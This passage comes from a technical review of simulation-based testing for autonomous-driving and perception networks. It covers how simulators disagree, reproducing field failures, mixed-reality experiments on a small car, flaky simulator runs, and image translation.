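| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 94% |

The same two simulators agreed on nearly all of one set of tests, but on only 53% of the tests found in PreScan, slightly above the 47% expected by chance. A high rate of agreement on one set of tests therefore does not guarantee that two simulators will agree on another.

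Much of the difference came from movement rather than images. About 125 of the tests found in each simulator no longer led to a near miss in the other, probably because the car or the pedestrian moved slightly differently. Of these, 106 from PreScan had been violations, so their result changed, compared with only 24 from Pro-SiVIC. Detection also differed for the tests found in PreScan, with PeVi detecting the pedestrian only in Pro-SiVIC in 45 tests and only in PreScan in 38.

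The failures also had different explanations in the two simulators. In PreScan, most violations occurred when the car was travelling faster than about 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed were the best predictors. The one consistent finding was that PeVi failed in every test at 72 km/h or more. An engineer with only one simulator could have spent time investigating a weakness that would not have appeared in the other.

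Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and choosing measures that depend less on a simulator's internal workings. The pedestrian's distance from the warning area in front of the car was the most consistent measure between simulators, while the time to collision often differed by more than 3.5 seconds. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) found a similar difference between measures when comparing simulation with a real vehicle. Geometric measures transferred directly, but rates of rotation transferred only after the researchers corrected for speed. The real vehicle had reached 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation.

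### Counting only shared failures

Testers can also use several simulators and report a failure only when they all agree. This reduces false alarms but can miss more failures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tests would fail on the physical car. Each of two simulators flags 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and their mistakes are independent. Either simulator alone would raise 90 false alarms and miss 20 failures, while requiring both to agree would give 9 false alarms and 36 missed failures.

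| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures found | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator fails | 80 of 100 | 90 | 47% |
| Both simulators fail | 64 of 100 | 9 | 88% |
| At least one of the two fails | 96 of 100 | 171 | 36% |

Counting only failures that occur in both simulators removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but also a fifth of the real failures that one simulator would have found. The benefit depends on the simulators' errors being independent. If both render roads without camera noise, they may miss the same failures and raise the same false alarms, so their agreement would add little information.

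Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call such simulators "digital siblings". They used BeamNG and a Udacity simulator to predict failures in the Donkey Car's digital twin. They trained each network on images from all three simulators and used the same weights in each. They then grouped thousands of generated roads by number of bends and sharpness of curves, and calculated the share of roads in each group on which the car left its lane. For each group, they multiplied the two siblings' shares to predict the twin's, so the prediction was zero if the car never failed in one sibling, even if it always failed in the other.

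The researchers tested three network designs, each with rendered images and with images translated to look real, for six cases in total. In four of them, the combined prediction correlated better with the twin's failures than either sibling simulator's prediction did. On average, its correlation was less than 0.01 higher than the better sibling's and about 0.09 higher than the worse sibling's. Combining simulators therefore mainly protected the team from relying on the worse one, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which one that is.

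In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran each test in two simulators during the search, rather than comparing the results afterwards, so the algorithm could prioritise roads that caused failures in both. They counted a failure as "valid", meaning that it did not depend on the simulator, if the network also failed the test in the other simulators. On average, 70% of the failures found this way were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a single simulator.

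Neither study checked its failures on a physical car. Biagiola and colleagues justify using the digital twin instead partly by citing *Mind the Gap!*, where steering angles in the twin matched those on the physical car. But in that experiment the car's path differed between the twin and the track, and about one in eight physical failures did not occur in the twin.

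## Can failures seen in operation be reproduced in simulation?

Engineers who can reproduce a failure in simulation can repeat it safely, look for its cause and test a repair. After the ExoMars lander crashed in October 2016, investigators recreated the circumstances in simulation and the simulated lander crashed too, according to *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018). Failures of perception networks are harder to reproduce, because they can depend on image details that appear in no log or simulator setting.

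### From a log to a simulated failure

To reproduce a failure, engineers recover the scene and everyone's movements from logs, set up the simulator to match, and run the same software. Any of these steps can omit or change whatever caused the original failure. If the system fails in the same way, engineers still have to show that the cause is the same, since a car can leave the road at the same bend for different reasons.

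| Contribution to the real failure | Step that loses it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian the network never detected | Recovering the scene | The log lists only detected objects |
| Glare from a low sun | Setting up the simulator | The simulator has no setting for reflections in the lens |
| A worn lane marking | Setting up the simulator | The asset library has only fresh markings |
| A chance pattern of sensor noise | Setting up the simulator | The simulator can match the amount of noise but not the pattern |
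| A late steering command from an overloaded computer | Running the software | The test computer is faster |

Perception failures are particularly hard to reproduce from logs. If the network misses a pedestrian and the log stores only the network's detections, a scene rebuilt from that log has no pedestrian, and the simulated car passes the test. To reproduce the failure, engineers need the camera images or data from another sensor.

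Testers who have the recorded images can start by running the same network on them offline. If the prediction error recurs, its cause is in the images. If it doesn't, the cause may be a delay, a difference between the car's computer and the test computer, or detail that compression removed when the car saved the images.

Simulation can also miss a failure by chance. If a car fails one run in 20 in some situation, ten runs in even a perfect simulator have about a 60% chance of producing no failure. Engineers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

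### Ordinary bugs in autopilots

Simulation can probably trigger most bugs in ordinary autopilot software. Timperley and colleagues studied ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that runs on more than a million drones, planes and other vehicles. They searched more than 29,000 changes to its code and found 228 that fixed a bug. Two researchers judged what it would take to trigger each bug, and a third person settled their disagreements.

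Of the 228 bugs, 10 need physical hardware, 13 need several events at the same time, and 22 need particular surroundings, such as wind or a person to throw the plane into the air. These groups may overlap, so at least 183 bugs (80%) need none of these conditions. One bug appeared when an operator sent a helicopter two commands to arm its motors. After disarming them, the operator could not arm them again. A simulator can trigger this bug with four commands and no scenery.

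The researchers classified the bugs mainly by reading the code changes and ran the faulty software only in some cases. For many bugs, they could not tell whether developers had found them in the field or in simulation. The researchers also suggest that simple bugs may be overrepresented because they are easier to report and fix. The sample contains only fixed bugs, so it leaves out failures that nobody managed to reproduce and repair.

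We can infer little about learned perception from the 80% figure. The arming bug causes the same failure whatever is in front of the camera, so even a crude simulator can trigger it. A network's error depends on pixel values, which differ between rendered and camera images. Obstacles, weather and unreliable sensors, which Timperley and colleagues count as environmental factors, matter for only a tenth of the ArduPilot bugs but would contribute to nearly every perception failure.

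Counting faults in a network the same way would also be difficult. The typical ArduPilot repair changed a few lines in a single file, which showed where the fault was. Retraining a network can change millions of weights at once, and those changes don't distinguish one fault from another.

### Rebuilding crashes from written reports

Accident reports are a large source of real situations for tests. *Automatically Reconstructing Car Crashes from Police Reports for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes AC3R, a tool by Gambi and colleagues that generates simulations from police reports. AC3R extracts the vehicles and their actions from the text and writes a program that moves simulated vehicles in the same way. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a review of testing research, AC3R is limited to simple crashes, such as rear-end collisions. It also needs well-formatted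 reports. *TARGET* (2023), a method for generating tests from traffic rules, avoids this restriction.

*SoVAR* (2024) describes tests of the Apollo driving system in situations rebuilt from 200 randomly chosen crash reports held by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Of the crashes, 79 happened at intersections, 53 at T-junctions and 68 on straight roads. Apollo caused collisions in some of the rebuilt situations. These collisions show that Apollo has difficulty with the situations, but they don't reproduce earlier Apollo failures, because NHTSA's reports mostly concern conventional vehicles.

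*Txt2Sce* (2025) comes closer because it uses reports about automated vehicles. It collected 387 reports that companies testing these vehicles had filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles, removed rear-end collisions, and used a large language model to interpret the remaining 180. Removing rear-end collisions may have excluded some perception failures, since a car may brake sharply and be hit from behind if its network detects an obstacle that isn't there.

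A written report can record a traffic situation, such as a van turning left across the path of an oncoming car, but not the images that reached the network. Engineers who rebuild the situation in simulation have to choose the van's paint, the sun's angle and the state of the road, and any of these could have caused the original error.

Many crash reconstructions leave out perception by giving the planning software the true position of every object. They can reproduce a planning failure, such as pulling out too late, but not a perception failure. The small indoor car stopped failing once its planning module had the true obstacle positions, so it would have passed such a reconstruction.

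### Replaying a recorded flight or drive

Logs describe motion much more precisely than written reports do. Drones that run PX4, another open-source autopilot, record their sensor readings, estimated position and commands. But *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) explains that sending the same commands to a simulated drone often produces a different flight. One second at full power will probably move the simulated drone a different distance, because its weight and motors don't exactly match the real drone's and wind may have affected the real flight.

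The SURREAL method searches for simulator settings that reproduce the recorded path. It starts with the settings, commands and obstacle information in the log. It then changes one property at a time, such as an obstacle's position, runs the simulation and keeps the change if the simulated path moves closer to the real one. It first moves each obstacle in steps of 4 metres. The steps double when repeated moves in one direction improve the match and halve when moves in both directions worsen it.

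Once the simulation matches the real flight, the method looks for small changes that make the simulated flight more dangerous, for example by bringing the drone closer to an obstacle. Khatiri and colleagues report that they accurately reproduced a real flight and found unstable behaviour and crashes in simulated variations of it.

If a simulated drone follows the same path as the real one, that is only weak evidence that it does so for the same reason. If the simulated drone is too heavy, the search may compensate by moving an obstacle a metre, so the path matches even though the obstacle is in the wrong place. The obstacle information also comes from the real drone's own sensors, so an obstacle that the drone located wrongly may start in the wrong place in the simulation. The method is therefore better suited to finding dangerous situations similar to a successful flight than to explaining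 a perception failure.

Engineers can use a driving log with camera images only for offline testing, because a retrained network that steers differently from the original would need images from positions the car never visited.

Neural rendering can supply the missing images. Engineers fit a model to the recordings and use it to generate views from new positions, so the network can drive through the reconstructed scene. The reconstruction can preserve details that no asset library contains, such as a particular worn marking or oil stain. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress in their mapping study that these images are still synthetic, even though the model learned their appearance from real measurements.

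The reconstruction can lose details too. Fitting one model to many frames tends to average out the noise in each. Glare that moved across the lens may appear as part of the road surface, or disappear. Engineers can check for such losses by rendering the scene from the car's original positions and running the network on those images before letting it steer. If the network no longer makes the original error, the reconstruction has lost whatever caused it, and a successful drive through it would prove little.

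There seems to be no published account from 2025 or 2026 of a developer or accident investigator reproducing a perception failure from the field in this way and confirming its cause.

### Searching for images that cause the same error

Engineers can also search a simulator's settings for images that make the network fail as it did on real ones. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) did this in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* for networks designed to monitor a driver's face. Two sort head poses into nine classes, and a third locates 27 points on the face. All three learned first from simulated faces and then from a mix of simulated faces and real photographs. On real test photographs, the pose networks were right about half the time and the facial-point network 80% of the time.

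Their method, SEDE, begins with the photographs that a network got wrong. For each one, it calculates a heatmap of how much each unit in one of the network's layers contributed to the output. It then groups photographs with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that they share a cause. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far, changes the simulated head, lamp and camera until the rendered face produces a similar heatmap. The test for similarity is

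d = ‖H(rendered) − H(central)‖ / r

Here H(central) is the heatmap of the most central photograph in the group, and r is the distance from that heatmap to the heatmap of the farthest photograph. A rendered face belongs to the group if d is 1 or less. Further searches look for faces in the group that the network gets wrong and, for each of these, a very similar face that it gets right.

| Network | Groups of real failures | Matched by rendered faces | Matched by rendered faces that also fail |
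|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Facial points, simpler simulator | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The search found failing simulated faces for 26 of the 31 groups (84%). In one group, the rendered faces matched but none caused an error. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the real failures involved jewellery, which their simulator cannot render.

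The detailed simulator has 23 settings, including some for freckles, oil and veins in the skin, while the simpler one has 13. The simpler simulator failed to match three groups for the head-pose task, which Fahmy and colleagues attribute to their limited control over it. That explanation is plausible, although the two simulators were also used with different networks and groups. The extra detail made the searches slower, taking an average of 400 hours instead of 80. Neither simulator has a setting for camera noise, so a failure caused by noise would either go unmatched or match a face that produces a similar heatmap for another reason.

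The evidence is weakest for the facial-point network. It failed on 57% of random simulated faces, compared with 20% of real ones, so failing simulated faces were easy to find. The faces from the search were only about 25% closer to the centre of their group than random failing faces, compared with 81% closer for the pose network with the same simulator.

By contrast, the pose networks failed on only 13% to 15% of random simulated faces but on about half of the real photographs. Random simulated tests would have made them look far better than they were, even though a directed search could find simulated versions of most of their failures.

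### From one real failure to a family of tests

An example from the study shows how a group of failing images becomes a family of tests. Suppose a pose network makes errors on photographs of a driver who is looking up and far to one side. After the search, a rule-learning algorithm compares the failing simulated faces with the passing ones and produces a list of rules, which apply in order:

1. If the head turns more than 50.34 degrees sideways, the network is wrong.
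2. Otherwise, if it turns less than 13.34 degrees, the network is right.
3. Otherwise, if it tilts more than 60 degrees and turns more than 30, the network is wrong.
4. Otherwise, if it tilts 60 degrees or less, the network is right.
5. In all other cases, the network is wrong.

Every failing face in the example also looks up by more than 10 degrees, so the method adds this condition to the description of the family. Engineers can then choose random settings that satisfy the description and render as many new tests as they need. Fahmy and colleagues rendered 500 for each of the 26 groups. In 25 of the groups, the network was significantly less accurate than on random simulated faces. For the two pose networks, accuracy fell from about 86% to between 6% and 80%, depending on the group.

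### Removing the suspected cause

To check the cause of an error, engineers can take a failing simulated face that is turned 55 degrees sideways and tilted up 20 degrees, and turn it back to 45 degrees without changing anything else. If the network is now right, as the rules predict, the sideways angle contributed to the error. The upward angle needs a separate check, because the network can be right on faces that look up just as much. The failing faces may share that angle without it causing the errors.

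A failure may also require several conditions at once. In 20 of the 26 groups, at least a quarter of the simulator settings had less than half the variance they had in random images. Fahmy and colleagues take this to mean that the failures usually depend on a combination of settings. If a failure requires both a turned head and a lamp on one side, removing either will stop it, so when testing each condition, engineers should restore the first before they remove the second.

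This establishes a cause only in the simulator. The same change also has to correct the error in the real world. To test this, engineers could photograph the driver at 55 and 45 degrees in the same light. If the network is wrong both times, something else probably caused the real error, and the simulated faces merely produced similar heatmaps.

Fahmy and colleagues did not test this with new photographs, but they retrained each network with 50 simulated faces from each family. Accuracy on real photographs rose from 80% to 86% for the facial-point network, from 52% to 56% for the pose network with the simpler simulator, and from 51% to 70% for the pose network with the other simulator. When they added the same number of random simulated faces instead, accuracy fell to 77% and 44% for the first two networks and rose only to 56% for the third. The families therefore seem to share something with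 the real failures. However, the researchers used the same test photographs to form the groups, score the retrained networks and pick the best of every three networks, so the gains might be smaller on new faces.

For a vehicle, engineers have to compare whole runs instead of single images. Suppose a car leaves its lane on a bend with a worn marking, late in the afternoon. Its engineers build the bend in a simulator and run the network 50 times in each of four conditions, with these invented results:

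| | Low sun | High sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Worn marking** | 41 failures | 38 failures |
| **Fresh marking** | 3 failures | 2 failures |

In simulation, the worn marking causes most of the failures and the sun has little effect. The engineers then return to the bend at the same time of day. The car leaves its lane in four of five runs with the worn marking and in none of five after they cover it with new tape. If the tape made no difference, the chance that all four failures would occur in the runs with the worn marking would be 1 in 42. If the car had still left its lane with the new tape, the simulation would have reproduced the failure without reproducing its cause.

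If engineers suspect that a worn road marking caused an error, but a physical repeat is too dangerous, they can restore the marking in the recorded images and run the network on them offline. Editing an image also changes its texture, which alone could affect the network's output. As a control, they should make an edit of similar size to another part of the road in the original images, leaving the marking worn. If the error disappears after that edit too, they cannot conclude that the worn marking caused it.

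## How much of the disagreement comes from the images?

To find out whether rendered images caused a disagreement, engineers can replace one simulated component at a time with its real counterpart and repeat the test. For example, they might first replace the simulated car with a physical one that still receives rendered images. If the physical car fails with rendered images but not with camera images, its failures depended on the rendered images.

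The order in which engineers replace components can change how much of the disagreement they attribute to each one. Suppose a car leaves the road only if its images are unfamiliar and its steering also responds slowly. Replacing either component prevents the failure, so whichever one the engineers replace first looks like the whole cause. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but five components have 32 combinations. Some are also impractical, because a simulated car cannot receive live camera images from places where there is no camera.

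### One network, four arrangements

Lambertenghi and colleagues applied this method to their small indoor car, using full simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop testing, mixed reality and real driving. They trained an end-to-end network with the DAVE-2 design on nearly 180,000 camera images, recorded over 50 laps of the first room and doubled by mirroring. Both obstacles were on straight stretches of the easy track, while on the hard track one was on a bend and the other just after it. The table shows how many runs failed.

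| Test | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
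| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The clearest result comes from the hard track, where the network kept failing when a physical car replaced the simulated one but stopped failing when a camera image replaced most of the rendered image. All ten runs with fully rendered images failed and all ten with a camera background passed, a split that would occur by chance about once in 185,000 tries. This is strong evidence that the images caused the false alarms, though only for one network on one track. Nobody tested a simulated car with camera images, so we don't know whether better images alone would have prevented the failures in full simulation.

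In the new room, the simulation missed failures instead. All six runs with a camera background failed and all three simulated runs passed, which would happen by chance one time in 84. The researchers expected the room to affect mainly perception, so they skipped the vehicle-in-the-loop tests. As a result, the images and the vehicle changed together, and the physical car's steering could have contributed to the failures. The modular system drove the same car round the same track without failing, so the car could complete it. However, that system gets its position from motion-capture cameras, so it can correct steering errors that the network might miss.

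Rendered images made the network fail in one room and pass in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator's unchanging appearance hid the differences between the rooms. Perhaps the rendered images of both rooms differed moderately from the training images, while the camera images closely matched them in the first room and differed greatly in the second. The network might then handle a moderate difference everywhere except on the hard track. The study doesn't compare the images from the two rooms, so this explanation is untested.

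### Differences between paths

The researchers also compared the car's paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would allow it:

F(A, B) = min over α, β of max over t of ‖A(α(t)) − B(β(t))‖

Here A and B are the two paths, and α and β determine how far the person and the dog have walked at time t.

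On the hard track, the network's average Fréchet distance from the real path was 3.55 metres with the physical car and rendered images, but 0.30 metres in mixed reality. Much of the larger figure probably comes from runs ending early. The car covered only 43% of the course with rendered images, and the Fréchet distance between two paths cannot be smaller than the distance between their end points.

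The easy track is more informative because every run finished. The distance was 0.53 metres in full simulation, 0.43 metres with the physical car and 0.27 metres in mixed reality. Using the physical car reduced the distance by 0.10 metres and adding the camera background reduced it by another 0.16 metres, so the images seem to have mattered somewhat more than the vehicle on this track. Some of the remaining 0.27 metres may be normal variation between runs, but the study doesn't report how far apart two real runs were.

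### A perception gap without visual texture

The modular system's results also point to perception, but they have no bearing on image texture because its sensor measures depth, at 256 by 192 points. The perception gap is in the measured distances, where simulated depths differed from real ones by about 11 centimetres on average.

The researchers blame the four real failures on obstacles that the sensor detected late. With the true obstacle positions, the car completed all eight runs, both in reality and in full simulation. If the true positions had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 26 chance of all four real failures occurring in the runs without those positions. Eight successful runs are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%.

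The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures are harder to explain. Full simulation and vehicle-in-the-loop testing both use simulated depth data, so only the vehicle differed. With eight runs each, the difference between two failures and none could easily be due to chance. The physical car's less precise driving may also have left too little room for an error in the obstacle's position. The driving alone evidently did not cause frequent failures, because the car passed every run with the true positions.

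### Steering, throttle and braking

To measure the actuation gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded commands from the physical car and replayed them in the simulator, repeating each test five times. The simulated values below are the physical values plus the average differences they report.

| Measurement | Physical car | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Turning radius, left | 1.79 m | 0.98 m |
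| Turning radius, right | 1.14 m | 0.98 m |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.16 m |
| Distance travelled at a fixed throttle | 2.87 m | 3.74 m |

The simulated car turned equally sharply in both directions, while the physical car turned much less sharply to the left. The researchers suspect that the digital twin's steering was calibrated on right turns. They also report that the simulated car's average speed was 0.43 metres per second below the physical car's 0.61. That is hard to reconcile with the simulated car's longer distance, because a car that travels farther in the same time must be faster on average. One of the two figures may have the wrong sign or cover a different period.

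Despite these large errors, replacing the simulated car with the physical one changed none of the network's results on the first two tracks. One reason may be that the network could correct for the errors by steering back. The course also had five right-hand bends and two left-hand ones, so it mostly tested the direction in which the twin was more accurate. Vehicle dynamics might matter more on a course with more left-hand bends, or at speeds where the tyres slip. When Borg and colleagues compared two commercial simulators, much of the disagreement came from movement rather than images.

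According to the study, vehicle-in-the-loop testing removes more than 90% of the difference between paths. That is unsurprising, because the physical car carries out the commands in both these tests and the fully physical ones. But braking distance in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests was 5 centimetres longer than in the fully physical tests, a larger error than the simulated car's 2 centimetres.

A difference in test setup can also look like a difference in the vehicle. If a real car enters a bend slightly faster than its simulated copy, it may run wide even though the simulator's physics is accurate. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how engineers can correct for this by using measurements from test-track runs to adjust the simulated scenarios before comparing simulated and real runs. They should check the result on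 other runs, since enough adjustment can make even a poor simulator fit the runs used to tune it.

### Camera pixels and rendered pixels

In mixed reality, the software calculates each pixel as

mixed = a × rendered + (1 − a) × camera

where a is the opacity of the virtual object at that pixel. Away from the obstacle, a is 0 and the pixel comes straight from the camera. For the depth sensor, the software keeps the smaller of the real and simulated distances, so that a virtual obstacle hides whatever is behind it.

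Lambertenghi and colleagues used twelve measures to compare rendered and mixed-reality images with camera images taken from the same positions. The mixed-reality images were closer to the camera images on all twelve, including the texture measures described earlier, local binary patterns and co-occurrence matrices. Five of the twelve appear below, for images with obstacles and images with lane markings.

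| Measure | Rendered, obstacles | Mixed, obstacles | Rendered, lanes | Mixed, lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (higher is closer) | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Local binary patterns (higher is closer) | 42,800 | 75,500 | 44,900 | 73,000 |
| Co-occurrence texture (lower is closer) | 465.65 | 9.12 | 533.19 | 181.80 |
| Distance between features of an image-recognition network (lower is closer) | 17.39 | 4.56 | 19.57 | 8.83 |
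| Fractal dimension, a measure of roughness (lower is closer) | 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.58 |

Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small windows, and is 1 for identical images. The co-occurrence score of 9.12 equals the mean squared error the study gives for the same images, so one of the two may be a copying error.

These scores would have improved no matter what had misled the network, because a mixed image consists mostly of camera pixels and so resembles a camera image in texture, colour, lighting and background. The researchers say that the low structural similarity of the rendered images explains the network's poor driving. But the same renderer supplied the images for the easy track, where the network passed every run. A low score alone therefore doesn't predict a failure, and the scores don't show which difference in the images mattered.

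Mixed reality also closes only part of the perception gap, because the obstacles are still rendered and may appear slightly out of position. The researchers measured how well the outlines of real and virtual obstacles matched by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. With one obstacle, this ratio fell from 0.81 at 40 centimetres to 0.68 at 160. With two obstacles side by side, it fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the same range, probably because of lens distortion near the edges of the image. A network that misjudges distant obstacles could therefore behave differently in mixed reality and in the real world.

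Mixed reality is useful mainly because a physical vehicle can encounter dangerous objects that aren't there. For example, a drone can fly into a virtual gate without damage. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) applies the technique to a self-driving vehicle by inserting virtual road users that behave dangerously into its camera images. The small-car experiment used the paper's approach of rendering only selected objects.

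### Delays

A vehicle also drives differently if its commands arrive late. During a delay of 150 milliseconds, the small car travels 9 centimetres at its typical speed of 0.6 metres per second. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres in the same time.

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the network and the modular system on the same desktop computer in all four arrangements, so differences in computing speed could not affect the comparison. This also avoided the delay a slower computer in the car would have added. The camera produced an image every 50 milliseconds, the simulator took about 12.5 milliseconds to render one, and the network took about 15 milliseconds to process it. The car received a command roughly every 50.5 milliseconds.

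The measurements show that each step finished before the next image arrived, but not how long the wheels took to respond to an event in front of the camera, since commands can arrive every 50 milliseconds and still be based on an old image. Delay is still an unlikely cause of the false alarms on the hard track, because the network also failed in full simulation, which used neither the motion-capture system nor the wireless link to the car.

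### Simulators that change their results

A test can also pass on one run and fail on another under identical conditions. Software engineers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated tests ten times each in the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. They used 1,000 tests for each combination of simulator and driving system, except for the slow Transfuser network, which had 100. The table shows the percentage of tests that passed in some of the ten runs and failed in others.

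| Simulator and driving system | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

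The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and driver, but 67% of the lane-keeping tests were flaky in one and fewer than 1% in the other. The tests with traffic also varied the weather, time of day and surrounding objects. Flakiness therefore depends heavily on the tests, and a simulator that is reliable on an empty road may be unreliable in traffic.

Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky CARLA tests to see what had changed between runs. Only one showed something physically impossible, the street disappearing from under the car. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning. The remaining 28 showed ordinary differences, such as the car hitting another vehicle in some runs and narrowly missing it in others. Testers who discard every flaky test, as Sorokin and colleagues say some do, would therefore lose many plausible near misses.

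The driving system can add randomness of its own. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) tried to rule this out by using a network with fixed weights and controlled randomness. They ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each and found that the number of traffic violations varied in 40 of them (31.3%). In one of these, the car drove through a barrier every time, but a software bug caused CARLA to record anywhere from zero to five collisions. In another, the car met a red car at a junction and either passed safely, hit it or got stuck.

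Osikowicz and colleagues ran 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and each gave the same result every time. This shows that repeatable simulation is possible. But they used a different driving system in MetaDrive, which relied on distance and lane sensors instead of camera images, so the comparison doesn't show that CARLA would become repeatable if it rendered simpler images.

The researchers suspect several causes. A simulator may run tasks such as rendering and traffic control at the same time, and these can finish in a different order on each run. The order of calculations matters because computers round their results. With four significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, whereas adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,001. A difference this small can grow if it makes one car reach a junction slightly earlier. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems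 with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also names physics calculations, rendering and simultaneous tasks as causes. Osikowicz and colleagues used an old version of CARLA, and they note that newer releases are meant to give more repeatable results.

If engineers compare only single runs, as the earlier Donkey Car study did, flakiness (variation between identical runs) can make a harmless replacement look like a cause. Lambertenghi and colleagues repeated every test, and the network's result was the same in every run of each arrangement, so random variation is unlikely to explain its false alarms and missed failures.

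Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which would take about 25 hours at five minutes a run. Ten runs per scenario are enough to find badly unstable tests but can easily miss a rare failure.

### An experiment that would isolate texture

None of these experiments shows how much of the disagreement comes from texture. When Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced the rendered background with a camera image, the floor's grain changed, but so did the lighting, colours, camera noise and everything visible behind the track. They also acknowledge that their simulator's rendering was not fully photorealistic and may have exaggerated the gap.

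Their equipment could support a more specific test. During a vehicle-in-the-loop run on the hard track, the physical car's camera and the simulator can both produce an image from the same position. Blurring each image slightly would give its coarse part, which contains the lighting, colours and large shapes. Subtracting the coarse part from the original would leave the fine part, which contains the grain and noise. Software could then combine the coarse part of one image with the fine part of the other and pass the result to the network.

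| | Fine part from the renderer | Fine part from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse part from the renderer** | Fully rendered: 5 of 5 runs failed | Not yet tested |
| **Coarse part from the camera** | Not yet tested | Camera image: 0 of 5 runs failed |

If texture caused the failures, the car should fail whenever the fine part is rendered. If lighting, colour or background caused them, it should fail whenever the coarse part is rendered. If it fails only when both parts are rendered, the network can handle either difference alone.

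The edge of a lane marking also contributes to the fine part, so if the two images are misaligned by a few pixels, the combined image could show a faint second marking. The software should therefore exchange fine detail only within surfaces and leave a margin around every outline. As a control, the researchers could exchange the fine parts of two camera images of different stretches of the same floor. If the car failed with those images too, the editing itself would be a likely cause.

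The experiment would also need more runs than the original. Five runs per condition are enough to detect a change from failing every time to never failing, but texture might have a smaller effect. About 40 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 80% to 50%. The researchers should also mix the conditions throughout the day, so that a draining battery or changing daylight doesn't affect one condition more than another.

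## Does making simulated images more realistic make test results transfer?

More realistic images can bring a network's outputs in simulation closer to its outputs on camera images. It is much less certain that they make driving tests end as they would on a physical vehicle, because researchers who translate images for such tests have rarely repeated the tests physically. The small-car experiment is somewhat encouraging, since the false alarms on its hard track disappeared when camera images replaced most of the rendered ones. But that experiment used real camera images, and a translator has to generate the detail that rendered images lack.

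Researchers can show that two sets of images look alike, that a network gives similar outputs on both, or that tests end the same way in simulation and on a physical system. Only the last shows that test results transfer. In their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that just 61 of 235 studies reported more than one type of measure, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour. They warn that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that test verdicts agree.

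### Translators trained on matching images

If engineers have a camera image r from the same position as each rendered image s, they can train a translator G to minimise the average difference per pixel:

L₁ = mean of |G(s) − r|

*A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) used this method for a miniature car and its digital twin, with 2,559 matching pairs from 16 drives. If the pairs line up well, this loss keeps objects in place, but it also removes grain. Suppose camera noise makes a pixel's value 48, 50 or 52 with equal probability. The translator can't predict the noise, so its average error is smallest if it always outputs 50. The translated road then has the right colour but is still too smooth.

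A generative adversarial network (GAN) can restore some of the grain. It adds a second network, the discriminator D, which learns to tell translated images from camera images while the translator learns to fool it:

L(G, D) = mean of log D(r) + mean of log(1 − D(G(s)))

Here D outputs the probability that an image came from a camera. Training adjusts D to increase L and G to reduce it. The discriminator easily recognises a road without grain, so the translator learns to add grain. Pix2Pix combines this loss with the pixel difference. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) used a high-resolution version, Pix2PixHD, to make images from a Mars simulator look real.

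### Translators trained without matching images

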